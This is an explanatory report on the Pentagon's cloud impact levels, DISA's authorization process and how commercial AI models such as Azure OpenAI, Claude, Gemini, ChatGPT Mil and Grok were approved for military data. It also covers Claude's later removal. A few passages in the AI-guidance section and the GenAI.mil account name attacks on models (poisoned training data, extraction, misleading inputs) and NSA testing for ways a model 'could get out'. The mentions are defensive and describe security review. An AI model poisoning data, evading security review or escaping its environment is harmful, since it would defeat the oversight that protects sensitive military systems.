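# Pentagon cloud impact levels and the authorization of commercial AI models

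## What the Pentagon's cloud impact levels are

The United States Department of Defense (DoD) uses four impact levels to decide what data a cloud service may hold. Impact Level 2 (IL2) is for public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 and IL5 are for unclassified information that needs protection, and IL6 is for classified information up to Secret. Commercial AI models reach the military mainly as cloud services, so these levels also determine which Pentagon data a model may process.

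A cloud service provider runs computers that customers use over a network. Customers may rent computing power, a platform for building software, or a finished application such as email. The Pentagon wants such services partly because they cost less than running its own servers, but using them puts its data on machines that another organization operates, often for other customers too. The impact level determines how well the provider must protect those machines, who else may use the service, and how military users connect to it.

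### Who sets the rules and who uses the services

The department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO) sets its cloud policy. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which works under the CIO's direction, turns that policy into detailed rules and publishes them as the DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. DISA's authorizing official also signs, on the CIO's behalf, the provisional authorizations that clear a service for a given level. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and recent documents use the abbreviation DoW.)

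Since 2024 the cloud security guide has come in two parts. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is for organizations that sell or run cloud services. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) introduces the part for their Pentagon customers, called mission owners. A mission owner is typically a program manager in an armed service or defense agency who needs a cloud service for a project such as a recruiting website or a maintenance database. The mission owner determines how sensitive the data is and picks an authorized service at the matching level. An authorizing official on the mission owner's side then accepts the remaining risk by granting an authority to operate.

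### What defines a level

DISA defines each level by both how sensitive the information is and how much harm would result if it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Information loses confidentiality when it leaks, integrity when someone improperly alters or destroys it, and availability when its users cannot access it.

The department measures the degree of harm on a scale that the whole federal government uses. DISA's *Department of Defense (DoD) Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2015), the first edition of the guide, defines a low-impact loss as one with a "limited" adverse effect on an organization's operations or assets, or on individuals. A moderate-impact loss has a "serious" effect, and a high-impact loss has a "severe or catastrophic" one. A mission owner rates a system on this scale and then finds the closest impact level.

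DISA writes the security baseline for each impact level as three letters, one each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The baseline is "MMx" for IL2 and IL4, meaning moderate confidentiality and integrity, and "HHx" for IL5 and IL6, meaning high for both. The "x" means that availability has no fixed value, so a mission owner who needs a service to stay up around the clock has to write that into the contract.

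In practice, the impact levels depend more on the sensitivity of the information than on potential harm. DISA uses the same phrase, a "serious adverse effect", in describing IL4, IL5 and IL6, so those levels differ by the type of information they cover and can't be distinguished by harm alone.

**Controlled unclassified information (CUI)** is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. DISA's 2015 guide gives export-controlled technology, personal information and health records as examples. The organization that owns the information is responsible for designating it as CUI.

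Federal law defines a **national security system** as a government information system that handles classified information or serves certain military and intelligence purposes, including intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking, the command of military forces, and weapons. A system that serves one of these purposes qualifies even if it handles no classified information. Routine business systems, such as payroll, do not qualify merely because the military runs them.

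The Pentagon builds on **FedRAMP**, the civilian Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. FedRAMP gives all federal agencies a standard way to assess a cloud service, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Assessors check the service against a baseline, a set of security controls from a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on failed logins. The Pentagon uses the Moderate and High baselines and adds controls or tightens the settings of existing ones, which it calls FedRAMP+. At IL4 and above, for example, DISA allows a privileged user three failed logins before an administrator has to unlock the account.

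FedRAMP has its own baselines, which vendors sometimes confuse with the Pentagon's impact levels. DISA warns that it is inaccurate to call a Pentagon level a "FedRAMP Impact Level". The FedRAMP baselines do not cover national security systems or classified information, which is one reason the military needs a separate scale.

### The four levels compared

The table uses the definitions DISA published in January 2025. NIPRNet is the Pentagon's main unclassified network, and SIPRNet is its network for information up to Secret.

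| Level | Data allowed | FedRAMP baseline | Who may share the service | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | Moderate or High | Anyone the provider sells to, including companies and the public | Internet |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | Moderate or High, plus Pentagon additions | Federal, state, local and tribal governments and companies that support them; in some cases other companies | NIPRNet for most Pentagon users; other approved private or internet connections for the rest |
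| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus Pentagon additions | A federal government or DoD-only community, including contractors running systems for it | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus Pentagon additions and controls for classified information | A federal government or DoD-only community, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other services | SIPRNet or other approved private circuits |

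An air base could have work at all four levels. Its public website belongs at IL2. The export-controlled drawings that its mechanics use to repair an aircraft part are CUI and would normally go to IL4. An unclassified system that commanders use to direct military crews during hurricane relief needs IL5, because a system used to command military forces is a national security system. A Secret plan for sending the base's aircraft to war needs IL6.

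The division between IL4 and IL5 is less strict than it appears in the table. National security systems must use IL5 or higher, but for ordinary CUI, the official responsible for categorizing the information decides whether IL4 gives enough protection, so two offices with similar records could reasonably choose differently. A mission owner may also put less sensitive data on a higher-level service, though DISA recommends matching the service to the actual risk.

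The network column reflects a change in who guards the connection. At IL2, users connect over the provider's own internet link, and the Pentagon relies on the boundary protection and monitoring that the provider gives all its customers. From IL4 upward, the Pentagon in effect extends its own network boundary to the provider. Traffic from NIPRNet passes through a gateway called a cloud access point, where military defenders can watch it and respond to an attack alongside the provider.

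IL6 differs most from ordinary commercial practice. All infrastructure for an IL6 service must be dedicated and separate, and only a provider under contract to a federal department or agency may offer one. For this reason, DISA does not consider IL6 services commercially available. It still expects their infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering. The IL6 version of a commercial product is therefore a second installation behind a different boundary.

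### The missing levels and the history of the guide

The gaps in the numbering are left over from an earlier scheme. Before 2015, DISA used the Cloud Security Model, which had six levels. Level 1 was for information approved for public release, and level 3 was for low-impact CUI. In the January 2015 guide, DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 to simplify the choice. It kept the old numbers for the remaining levels so they would still match earlier documents.

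The new guide followed a December 2014 memo in which the DoD CIO let the armed services and defense agencies acquire commercial cloud services themselves, provided that the cloud services met at least the FedRAMP requirements and those of the guide. The 2015 edition also lowered the starting baseline for every level from high to moderate, because DISA judged that moderate suited most of the systems likely to move to commercial clouds. FedRAMP had no High baseline at the time, and DISA wrote that it would consider adopting one when it became available. IL5 and IL6 now start from that High baseline. The controls required for an authorization at a given level therefore depend on which edition of the guide applied.

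DISA published the second release of its guide in March 2016 and the third, *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017), a year later. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022) described Release 4 as the first update in almost five years. Release 4 narrowed the differences between the Pentagon's requirements and FedRAMP's, and gave more guidance on when one program could rely on the other's work.

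In 2024 DISA replaced Release 4 with the separate documents for providers and mission owners, and moved to the fifth revision of the federal catalog of controls. The numbering restarted, so "Version 1, Release 2" can mean either the single guide of March 2016 or the provider document of January 2025. The mission owners' rules are numbered separately. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a set of technical checks for customers, had reached Release 3 by August 2025.

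Sources conflict on which release of the provider document is current. The cloud vendor Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) still listed Release 6 of December 2025 as current on August 27, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the security consultancy InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) had described Release 7. Release 7 is the better-supported answer because InfusionPoints quotes the new text and cites both the document and DISA's revision history under the date June 30, 2026. DISA's public page, *DoD Cloud Computing Security*, gives no release number. It describes the guide as "constantly evolving" and invites comments at any time.

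Most of the Release 7 changes that InfusionPoints reports concern personnel. DISA now treats all of a provider's staff who have access to the information systems as administrators. At IL4, IL5 and IL6 they need a Tier 3 background investigation, which the government also uses for Secret clearances. IL6 adds further conditions, including US citizenship and eligibility for access to classified information. Cleaners and delivery workers may still enter under escort if they have no electronic access. InfusionPoints sells help with such assessments, so it has some interest in making the changes sound demanding, but it calls them limited and mentions no change to the four levels. Knox Systems' summary of Release 6 lists the same four levels, so the January 2025 definitions still appear to apply.

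### Where the scale ends

The three main levels of US classification are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) covers information only up to Secret. For anything higher, it refers readers to other department and intelligence community policies, and notes that the intelligence community offers its own approved clouds. The central rule there is Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), in which the Director of National Intelligence sets out how intelligence agencies manage the security risks of their information systems. An official must still accept the risk of running a system, but under the intelligence community's rules.

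People in the field sometimes call a Top Secret cloud "IL7", continuing the Pentagon's numbering. The label is at best semi-official, since the January 2025 guide defines no level above IL6.

Contracts can make the boundary between the impact levels and Top Secret hard to see, because a single contract may cover both. The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which the Pentagon awarded to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, covers work from unclassified to Top Secret, as Knox Systems notes. A company on that contract may sell the military both IL2 through IL6 services and Top Secret services. A DISA provisional authorization at one of the four levels would not cover Top Secret data, so when a vendor advertises an "IL7" service, it is useful to ask which agency authorized it and under what rules.

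## What the rules require before a cloud service is authorized

The Pentagon authorizes a commercial cloud service in two steps. DISA grants a provisional authorization (PA), and an official on the mission owner's side then grants an authority to operate (ATO) for a particular job. The department normally assesses the technology products and services it buys without authorizing them, but DISA explains that the DoD CIO decided the risks of cloud computing called for a different approach.

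### The provisional authorization

A provider needs no written PA at IL2, because DISA treats a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization as automatic approval. DISA can withdraw that approval by memo if the service becomes too risky. From IL4 upward, a Pentagon component, such as an armed service or defense agency, must sponsor the service through a DISA website, so a company needs at least one interested military customer before the process can start.

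An outside firm with FedRAMP accreditation then tests the service's security controls and writes a security assessment report. The provider normally hires this firm, so the government's review is an important check. The sponsor and DISA's assessors validate the report, DISA's assessors write an overall risk determination, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant the PA. A PA at one level automatically covers the lower levels.

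The amount of new testing depends on what other agencies have already done. DISA prefers to start from an authorization by FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, because Pentagon staff took part in that review. (FedRAMP's terms have since changed. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, an undated page for Amazon's military customers, now calls the board's authorization of AWS a "FedRAMP Certification".) DISA can also start from a civilian agency's ATO, but reviewers must then look for risks that the agency accepted and the Pentagon should not. If neither exists, a Pentagon organization can pay for a full assessment of a commercial service, provided it has a validated need that only this service can meet.

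The assessor tests the service against the FedRAMP+ requirements as well as the FedRAMP baseline. The Pentagon adds these requirements because, unlike the rest of the government, it must categorize all its systems under a standard written for national security systems. DISA's guide for mission owners lists the requirements, which include keeping all data and processing under US jurisdiction and restricting who may administer the systems. Some kinds of data, such as personal information, require further sets of controls called overlays. At IL4, a service that already meets FedRAMP High can qualify after a lighter review of its general readiness and its staff clearance policy, with extra controls only where the data or mission requires them.

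DISA also considers some matters not on the list of controls. At IL4 and IL5, for example, a service must still work if the military disconnects from the internet during a conflict or cyberattack. A chatbot that uses live web searches would have to keep working without them.

DISA describes the resulting PA as a "provisional or partial risk acceptance". The assessment does not determine whether the service meets the separate policies for connecting to NIPRNet. It also excludes any software that customers need to operate or configure the service; that software goes through the department's normal software approval.

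### The authority to operate

The mission owner must make a business case for using the cloud, and DISA requires that case to consider DISA's own cloud services as an alternative. After choosing an authorized offering, the mission owner registers the network connections it will use and arranges for a military cyber defense team to monitor it. A written agreement with the provider must state who is responsible for each security task.

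Before granting an authorization to operate, the authorizing official has to review the FedRAMP and provisional authorization (PA) documents for risks the mission would take on. If a risk is unacceptable, the mission owner can add a safeguard or ask the provider to add one, and write it into the contract. The PA assessment does not cover some of the controls that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) suggests for these contracts, so the mission owner has to check them.

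An ATO from one component permits use only within that component. A service that several components will use needs a PA from DISA. The DoD CIO and DISA can designate a commercial product as an enterprise service. A single enterprise ATO can then cover any component that chooses to rely on it, which removes much of the repeated work in the second step.

### An example: one company's chatbot on another's cloud

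Suppose company A sells a chatbot that runs on company B's cloud, which already has an IL5 provisional authorization (PA). An Army maintenance office wants to use the chatbot with sensitive repair records.

| Part of the system | Who assesses it | What it inherits | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B's cloud | An accredited outside firm, then DISA | Nothing from A | DISA's authorizing official, through B's PA |
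| Company A's chatbot | An accredited outside firm, then DISA | B's controls and B's weaknesses | DISA's authorizing official, through a separate PA for A |
| The Army office's use of the chatbot | The Army office and its security reviewers | Most controls from A and B, with the risks that remain | The Army's authorizing official, through an ATO |

Company A cannot rely on B's authorization alone. DISA grants a PA to a specific offering, not to a whole company. An application that runs on an authorized cloud still needs its own PA because it has to meet many of the same requirements as the cloud. For example, A's chatbot could let one user read another's conversations even if B's servers are well protected.

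Inheritance saves A from proving again what B has already proved. AWS tells its customers that they inherit its controls for physical security, environmental protection and storage media, and no longer have to describe in detail how they meet them. AWS and the customer are each responsible for their own part of the other controls. Company A would likewise not have to show that B's data centers have guards. But if B fails to meet a control, that failure also becomes part of A's security record.

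If the chatbot sends documents to a third company for translation, A has to disclose that too. If the translation service has no PA, the assessor examines it as part of the chatbot, but the translation company does not receive its own authorization. A is contractually responsible for everything its subcontractors do, so DISA strongly recommends building only on services that already have a PA.

The Army office has less to do than if it had built its own system. For a finished application, DISA makes the provider responsible for securing everything from the physical network to the software. The office remains responsible for its data, user accounts and any settings it controls. It would decide, for example, which employees may use the chatbot and which records they may paste into it.

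If company B instead offered company A's model as a feature of B's own cloud, B would be the service provider, and the provisional authorization (PA) would belong to B's offering. The military could then use A's model without A holding any authorization itself.

### Keeping and losing an authorization

After granting a PA, DISA expects monthly vulnerability scans and a yearly assessment. A provider must give 30 days' notice of any significant change, and DISA can revoke the PA if the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk. A provider that might change owners must give six months' notice so that mission owners have time to retrieve their data.

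DISA can also revoke a PA if the service loses its FedRAMP authorization or the provider stops meeting its obligations. If company B lost its PA, company A could lose its own as a result. But DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and commits to working with the provider on the problem first.

When DISA changes the guide, a provider whose service already has a PA must submit a plan within 30 days and comply by the service's next annual assessment. A valid PA may therefore be based on older requirements for up to a year, and mission owners have to decide whether they can accept the difference.

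### Data, training and staff

The Pentagon owns all the data that its users place or create in a cloud service. DISA prohibits providers from using that data in any way the contract does not specify, and from mining email, files or communications for other purposes. Company A therefore could not train its next model on soldiers' prompts unless its contract allowed it.

Providers keep the logs they create about how customers use the service, unless the contract says otherwise. They need these logs for billing, capacity planning and spotting malicious activity. A record of when someone logged in is clearly one of these logs. A safety log that quotes a user's prompt is harder to classify, and a careful contract would specify who owns it.

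In September 2026 the department's CIO issued an instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), that restricts the use of AI tools to develop the department's proprietary software. Components may use these tools only if the vendor guarantees by contract that it will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train public models or any other model outside the department. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, links these rules to officials' concern that sensitive information could leak through commercial AI tools.

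DISA also wants mission owners to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls. If an application can't support this, the mission owner's authorizing official has to accept the risk. This encryption protects saved conversations, but a chatbot still has to process readable text while answering.

At IL4 and IL5, anyone on the provider's staff with access to the systems or the data must be a US citizen, a US national or another "US person", a legal category that includes permanent residents. AI companies recruit worldwide, so some of the people who built a model may be unable to help run its military version.

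The rules for sharing hardware at IL5 are less clear. In one passage of the January 2025 guide, DISA allows providers to separate Pentagon systems from other unclassified ones by software alone. In another, which is marked as under review, it requires physical separation at IL5 from any customer outside the federal government. If the stricter rule applies, an AI company needs a separate set of servers for its federal customers, which is expensive for large models.

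### What IL6 adds

An IL6 service must run as a closed, self-contained Secret environment in facilities approved for classified information. DISA's January 2025 guide required staff with access to be US citizens with a Secret clearance, and required a more thorough investigation of people whose work could affect the whole government. At least five employees had to have undergone the more thorough investigation so that the provider could join higher-level meetings with officials.

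The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) joins the review of IL6 services outside military premises. It oversees how companies protect classified information and grants their facility clearances. DISA and DCSA jointly validate the security assessment report. The provider must have cleared staff, including its top corporate management, or show that it can meet the clearance requirements. The mission owner's official must also grant an ATO, as at the other levels.

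Newcomers have trouble getting these clearances because DCSA can clear a facility only when a contract requires access to classified information. Without a cleared facility, a provider cannot get an IL6 PA. DISA acknowledges that a provider cannot get the PA before it wins a contract, unless it already has an IL6 service or other contracts have already put its service in a cleared facility. This gives companies with existing classified work an advantage, but a newcomer can have one of them host its product, as Palantir hosted Anthropic's Claude models.

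### The procurement rule

The IL6 problem is more serious because a cloud provider normally needs a PA before the Pentagon awards it a contract. The rule is in subpart 239.76 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to federal purchasing rules. According to DISA's summary, the PA must be at the appropriate level. A company may bid without one if it can show that it will get the PA in time. The same applies to resellers and to firms that build someone else's cloud service into a larger product.

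The rule has two exceptions. The DoD CIO can waive the requirement, and DISA's summary lists no criteria for a waiver. The department may also award a contract before the provider has a PA if the service is private and will run in US government facilities, but the provider must have the PA before the service goes into use. The second exception lets a new IL6 provider win a contract without a PA only if it is willing to install its product on government premises. A PA for the ordinary commercial version does not cover such an installation, but can inform its assessment.

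According to Crowell & Moring, a separate DFARS clause, 252.239-7010, requires a company to follow the security guide once it has a contract. A provider that loses its PA and does not fix the cause may be in breach of contract.

### What the rules require of AI models

The cloud security guide has no section on AI. Under the January 2025 text, DISA would authorize a chatbot by the same process as an email service, with the same rules on data, facilities and staff. The limited changes in Release 7 probably did not alter this.

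The CIO's office covers AI in a separate document, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure needs an ATO, which for a cloud system means following the cloud security guide. The model doesn't need an ATO. Instead, the system's owners put it through a process called Assess Only and add the results to the infrastructure's authorization package. The evidence should cover where the model came from, how it was trained, what security scans found and how it performed in testing. It should also include a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software's components.

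Some of the threats are specific to machine learning, including poisoned training data, attempts to extract information about the training data, reverse engineering of the model, and inputs designed to mislead it. DoD matches these threats to existing security controls but leaves each organization to choose the controls that fit. It concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough.

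Under this guidance, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization. The authorizing official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorization. DISA's 30-day notice rule covers significant changes, which FedRAMP defines as those that change the scope of an authorization or affect the system's boundary. AI companies often replace their models, and a new version could behave quite differently while running on the same servers behind the same boundary. Whether anyone reviews it before soldiers use it may depend on how officials interpret these terms.

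The guide is also about cybersecurity and sets no standard for how well a model should work. DoD states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance results when making decisions. The guide refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for performance expectations. An official could follow the guidance fully and still authorize a secure chatbot that often gives wrong answers.

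The September 2026 instruction requires DoW components to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them afterward. The components choose the benchmarks, and the requirement appears in a part of the instruction about software development, so it is unclear whether it applies more broadly. The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to code that affects security or safety, and software teams to record which models and versions they used.

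It also gives the 2025 AI guide more force. The CIO's office had described that guide as tailoring guidance and best practices. Now components may use an AI tool to develop the department's proprietary software only if the tool's maker followed the guide's cybersecurity requirements and the department has formally approved the tool. It is not obvious how to apply this, since the guide lets organizations choose which of its controls are appropriate.

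Impact levels also affect AI-assisted development. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon guide for software teams, warns that when a team works at IL2 on software for an IL5 system, its output must meet IL5 constraints. Generating the code with a less restricted AI tool at IL2 doesn't exempt it from those constraints.

The CIO's office is also changing how the department handles cybersecurity risk in general. It launched the Software Fast Track in 2025 to approve software faster by relying more on outside assessors and software bills of materials. The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, announced in September 2025, is meant to replace periodic paperwork with automation and continuous monitoring. Neither reform has ended the two-step process for cloud services. Under the September 2026 instruction, DISA still issues the PAs, and software that the department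 uses as a cloud service still needs an ATO.

All of these documents set out what officials and companies must check. To find out whether they did so for a particular product, a reader would need the assessor's report, DISA's determination of risk, the PA and the mission owner's ATO. These circulate mainly among the provider, its assessor and its government customers. AWS, for instance, gives military organizations and contractors its security documents on request. When a company announces that its chatbot has an IL5 authorization, the public can look up the rules that applied but usually can't see which weaknesses the assessor found or which risks officials accepted.

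## What the public record shows about AI models authorized since 2024

Authorization documents are rarely public, but companies and the Pentagon usually announce the outcome. Their announcements show that commercial AI models have reached sensitive military data by three routes. A cloud provider can add a model to a cloud that DISA has already authorized, an integrator such as Palantir can host the model, or the Pentagon can offer it through GenAI.mil, its department-wide portal.

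### Adding a model to an authorized cloud

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to government customers through a service called Azure OpenAI. Microsoft's government cloud, Azure Government, has had an IL5 provisional authorization since 2017. By September 3, 2024, DISA had approved Azure OpenAI as a service within that cloud's IL4 and IL5 authorization, according to *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5*, an announcement by Wes Anderson of Microsoft (wesand, 2024). The approval extended Microsoft's authorization and did not give OpenAI one of its own.

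The classified versions needed separate approvals. By May 2024 Microsoft had placed GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud, cut off from the internet, for the Pentagon to test. The service was not yet accredited for wider use, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. Accreditation came in January 2025, when Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI and 25 other products had met the intelligence community's rules under ICD 503. DISA authorized the service at IL6 in early February, but Microsoft did not announce this until April 16, in Phillips (2025), *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. The Top Secret approval came before the Secret one because different authorities make the two decisions.

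Google's cloud has had an IL5 authorization since 2022. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists Gemini among the services covered at IL4 and IL5 but doesn't give the date DISA added it. Google runs military work in the same data centers as its public cloud and uses software to keep the two separate. That could become a problem if DISA enforces the stricter of its two IL5 rules on sharing hardware.

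Amazon offers AI models through its Bedrock service. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, customers can use Claude on Bedrock for IL4 and IL5 work in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government customers. Anthropic also offers Claude in Amazon's Secret region, at IL6, and in its Top Secret regions. For classified work, Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security customers. Anthropic gives no dates for these approvals.

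Anthropic tells customers that FedRAMP and Pentagon authorizations apply to cloud services and that a model is only a software component inside one. This is consistent with DISA's rules, but the choice of model still matters. Anthropic says AWS authorizes each Bedrock model in GovCloud separately. The IL5 authorization for Google's Vertex AI platform covers Gemini, but Anthropic says customers can't use Claude on Vertex AI for IL5 work. A mission owner therefore has to check that the exact combination of model, service and cloud region is authorized.

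### Using an integrator's environment

Anthropic first reached IL6 through Palantir, a data-analysis company that works mainly for government and defense customers. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir ran the models on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that DISA had already accredited at IL6.

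Claude reached IL6 about three months before Azure OpenAI, although Anthropic had no classified cloud of its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, companies that have already mastered the government's contracting requirements have an advantage. Anthropic gained that advantage by working with one such company.

Palantir also runs FedStart, a program that lets other companies offer their software inside Palantir's authorized environment. Anthropic turned to FedStart in April 2025 with IL5 as a goal. It now sells Claude for Government through FedStart with a FedRAMP High authorization, but tells customers that the product is not an IL5 environment. Palantir has an IL5 authorization for its own cloud service, but the products it hosts don't automatically share that authorization.

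### The department-wide portal

With the first two routes, each mission owner has to find a service and authorize its use. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, to give more than three million military and civilian personnel direct access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini for Government was the only model at launch. The Department of War described every tool on the portal as certified for CUI and IL5. It also promoted Gemini's use of Google Search as a way to reduce hallucinations (invented answers), which concerns answer quality rather than cloud security.

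GenAI.mil had more than one million users within two months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million at the start of July. The department put the figure at just over 1.7 million at the end of August, so growth had slowed considerably. These figures count everyone who has ever joined and don't show how many people use the portal regularly.

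The other models took longer to arrive. The Department of War signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025 and aimed to add its Grok models in early 2026, according to *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. The department announced ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Both went live at IL5 on August 31, ChatGPT in a version called ChatGPT Mil and Grok as Grok for Government, under the brand Starshield AI. ChatGPT took 203 days from announcement to launch, and Grok took at least eight months.

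Security work accounts for at least part of the delay. In June an OpenAI official still expected to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had to build ChatGPT Mil separately from the commercial product because it would handle CUI. A former official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous" and said a product had to satisfy both DISA, which builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. If this anonymous account is right, AI models undergo more review than the cloud security guide requires.

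By then, OpenAI's models had been available at IL5 through Azure for almost two years. ChatGPT Mil still went through months of testing because it was a different product in a different environment.

The table lists the authorizations that companies and the department have announced. It gives launch dates for the tools on GenAI.mil because the department has not announced when it approved each one.

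| Model or service | Where it runs | Level | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Azure Government | IL4 and IL5 | By September 3, 2024 | wesand |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir's environment on AWS | IL6 | November 2024 | Anthropic and Palantir |
| Azure OpenAI | Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | January 2025 | DefenseScoop |
| Azure OpenAI | Azure Government Secret | IL6 | Early February 2025 | Phillips |
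| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | December 9, 2025 | Department of War |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | IL5 | August 31, 2026 | Department of War |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | IL5 | August 31, 2026 | Department of War |
| Gemini | Google Cloud | IL4 and IL5 | Not given | Google Cloud |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS GovCloud | IL4 and IL5 | Not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Gov on Bedrock | AWS Secret and Top Secret regions | IL6 and Top Secret | Not given | Anthropic |

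### The 30-day goal

The Pentagon had set a much faster target a month before the ChatGPT announcement. In a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to work with vendors so that it could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

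The 30-day goal and ChatGPT's 203 days are not directly comparable, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public, while the 203 days started when the Pentagon announced a partnership. Judging whether ChatGPT Mil met the goal would require knowing which model versions it contained at launch and when OpenAI had released them, and the department's announcement gave neither. The 203 days do show that a new product can take many months to reach users even when the Pentagon's leaders are pressing for speed.

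Updates to an existing product may go faster. Anthropic says that Claude for Government usually gets new models shortly after their commercial release. On Bedrock, where AWS authorizes each model separately, the 30-day goal would be harder to meet.

Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" that slow ATOs, data sharing and testing, and called for organizations to accept one another's ATOs quickly. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning risks from AI systems that don't behave as intended. The department did not mention any waiver when it launched ChatGPT Mil and Grok.

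### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* named eight companies that would deploy AI on classified networks at IL6 and "IL7", the informal label for Top Secret: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup.

The department announced only agreements and didn't mention DISA or provisional authorizations, but some press coverage made the agreements sound like authorizations. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' AI as "now approved" for both levels. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The department didn't say when the models would become available.

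The practical effect of the agreements also varied by company. Microsoft already had OpenAI's models running at IL6 and Top Secret, so it may have needed little new approval. A newcomer such as Reflection would still need a cleared environment, either its own or another company's.

At least two companies' models appear to have gone live on classified systems since then. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described how users of Maven, a Palantir system on classified networks, were responding to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael didn't specify an impact level or say whether the other companies' models were in use.

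Michael said the agreements were a way to avoid depending on one supplier. He said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Claude. Yet Microsoft had offered OpenAI's models at every classification level since early 2025. If Michael was right, those authorizations had led to little use.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The military began using Claude in various operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memo directly conflicted with those prohibitions because it required the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

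The dispute escalated within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the DoD CIO ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

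Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets the department exclude products that pose certain national security risks. The exclusion was separate from the cloud authorization process. Anthropic still listed Claude as available at IL5 and IL6 through AWS after an appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. A service can apparently keep its authorization while the Pentagon bars its staff from using it.

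The Pentagon mainly argues that it must be able to use the software it buys for all lawful purposes. Two of the three appeals judges also raised technical concerns at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so these technical concerns alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Claude. The judges also pointed to the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which is specific to the company.

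Anthropic says it wanted contractual limits on two dangerous uses and the government punished it for refusing to drop them. In its latest court filing, it argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also warns that the appeals ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

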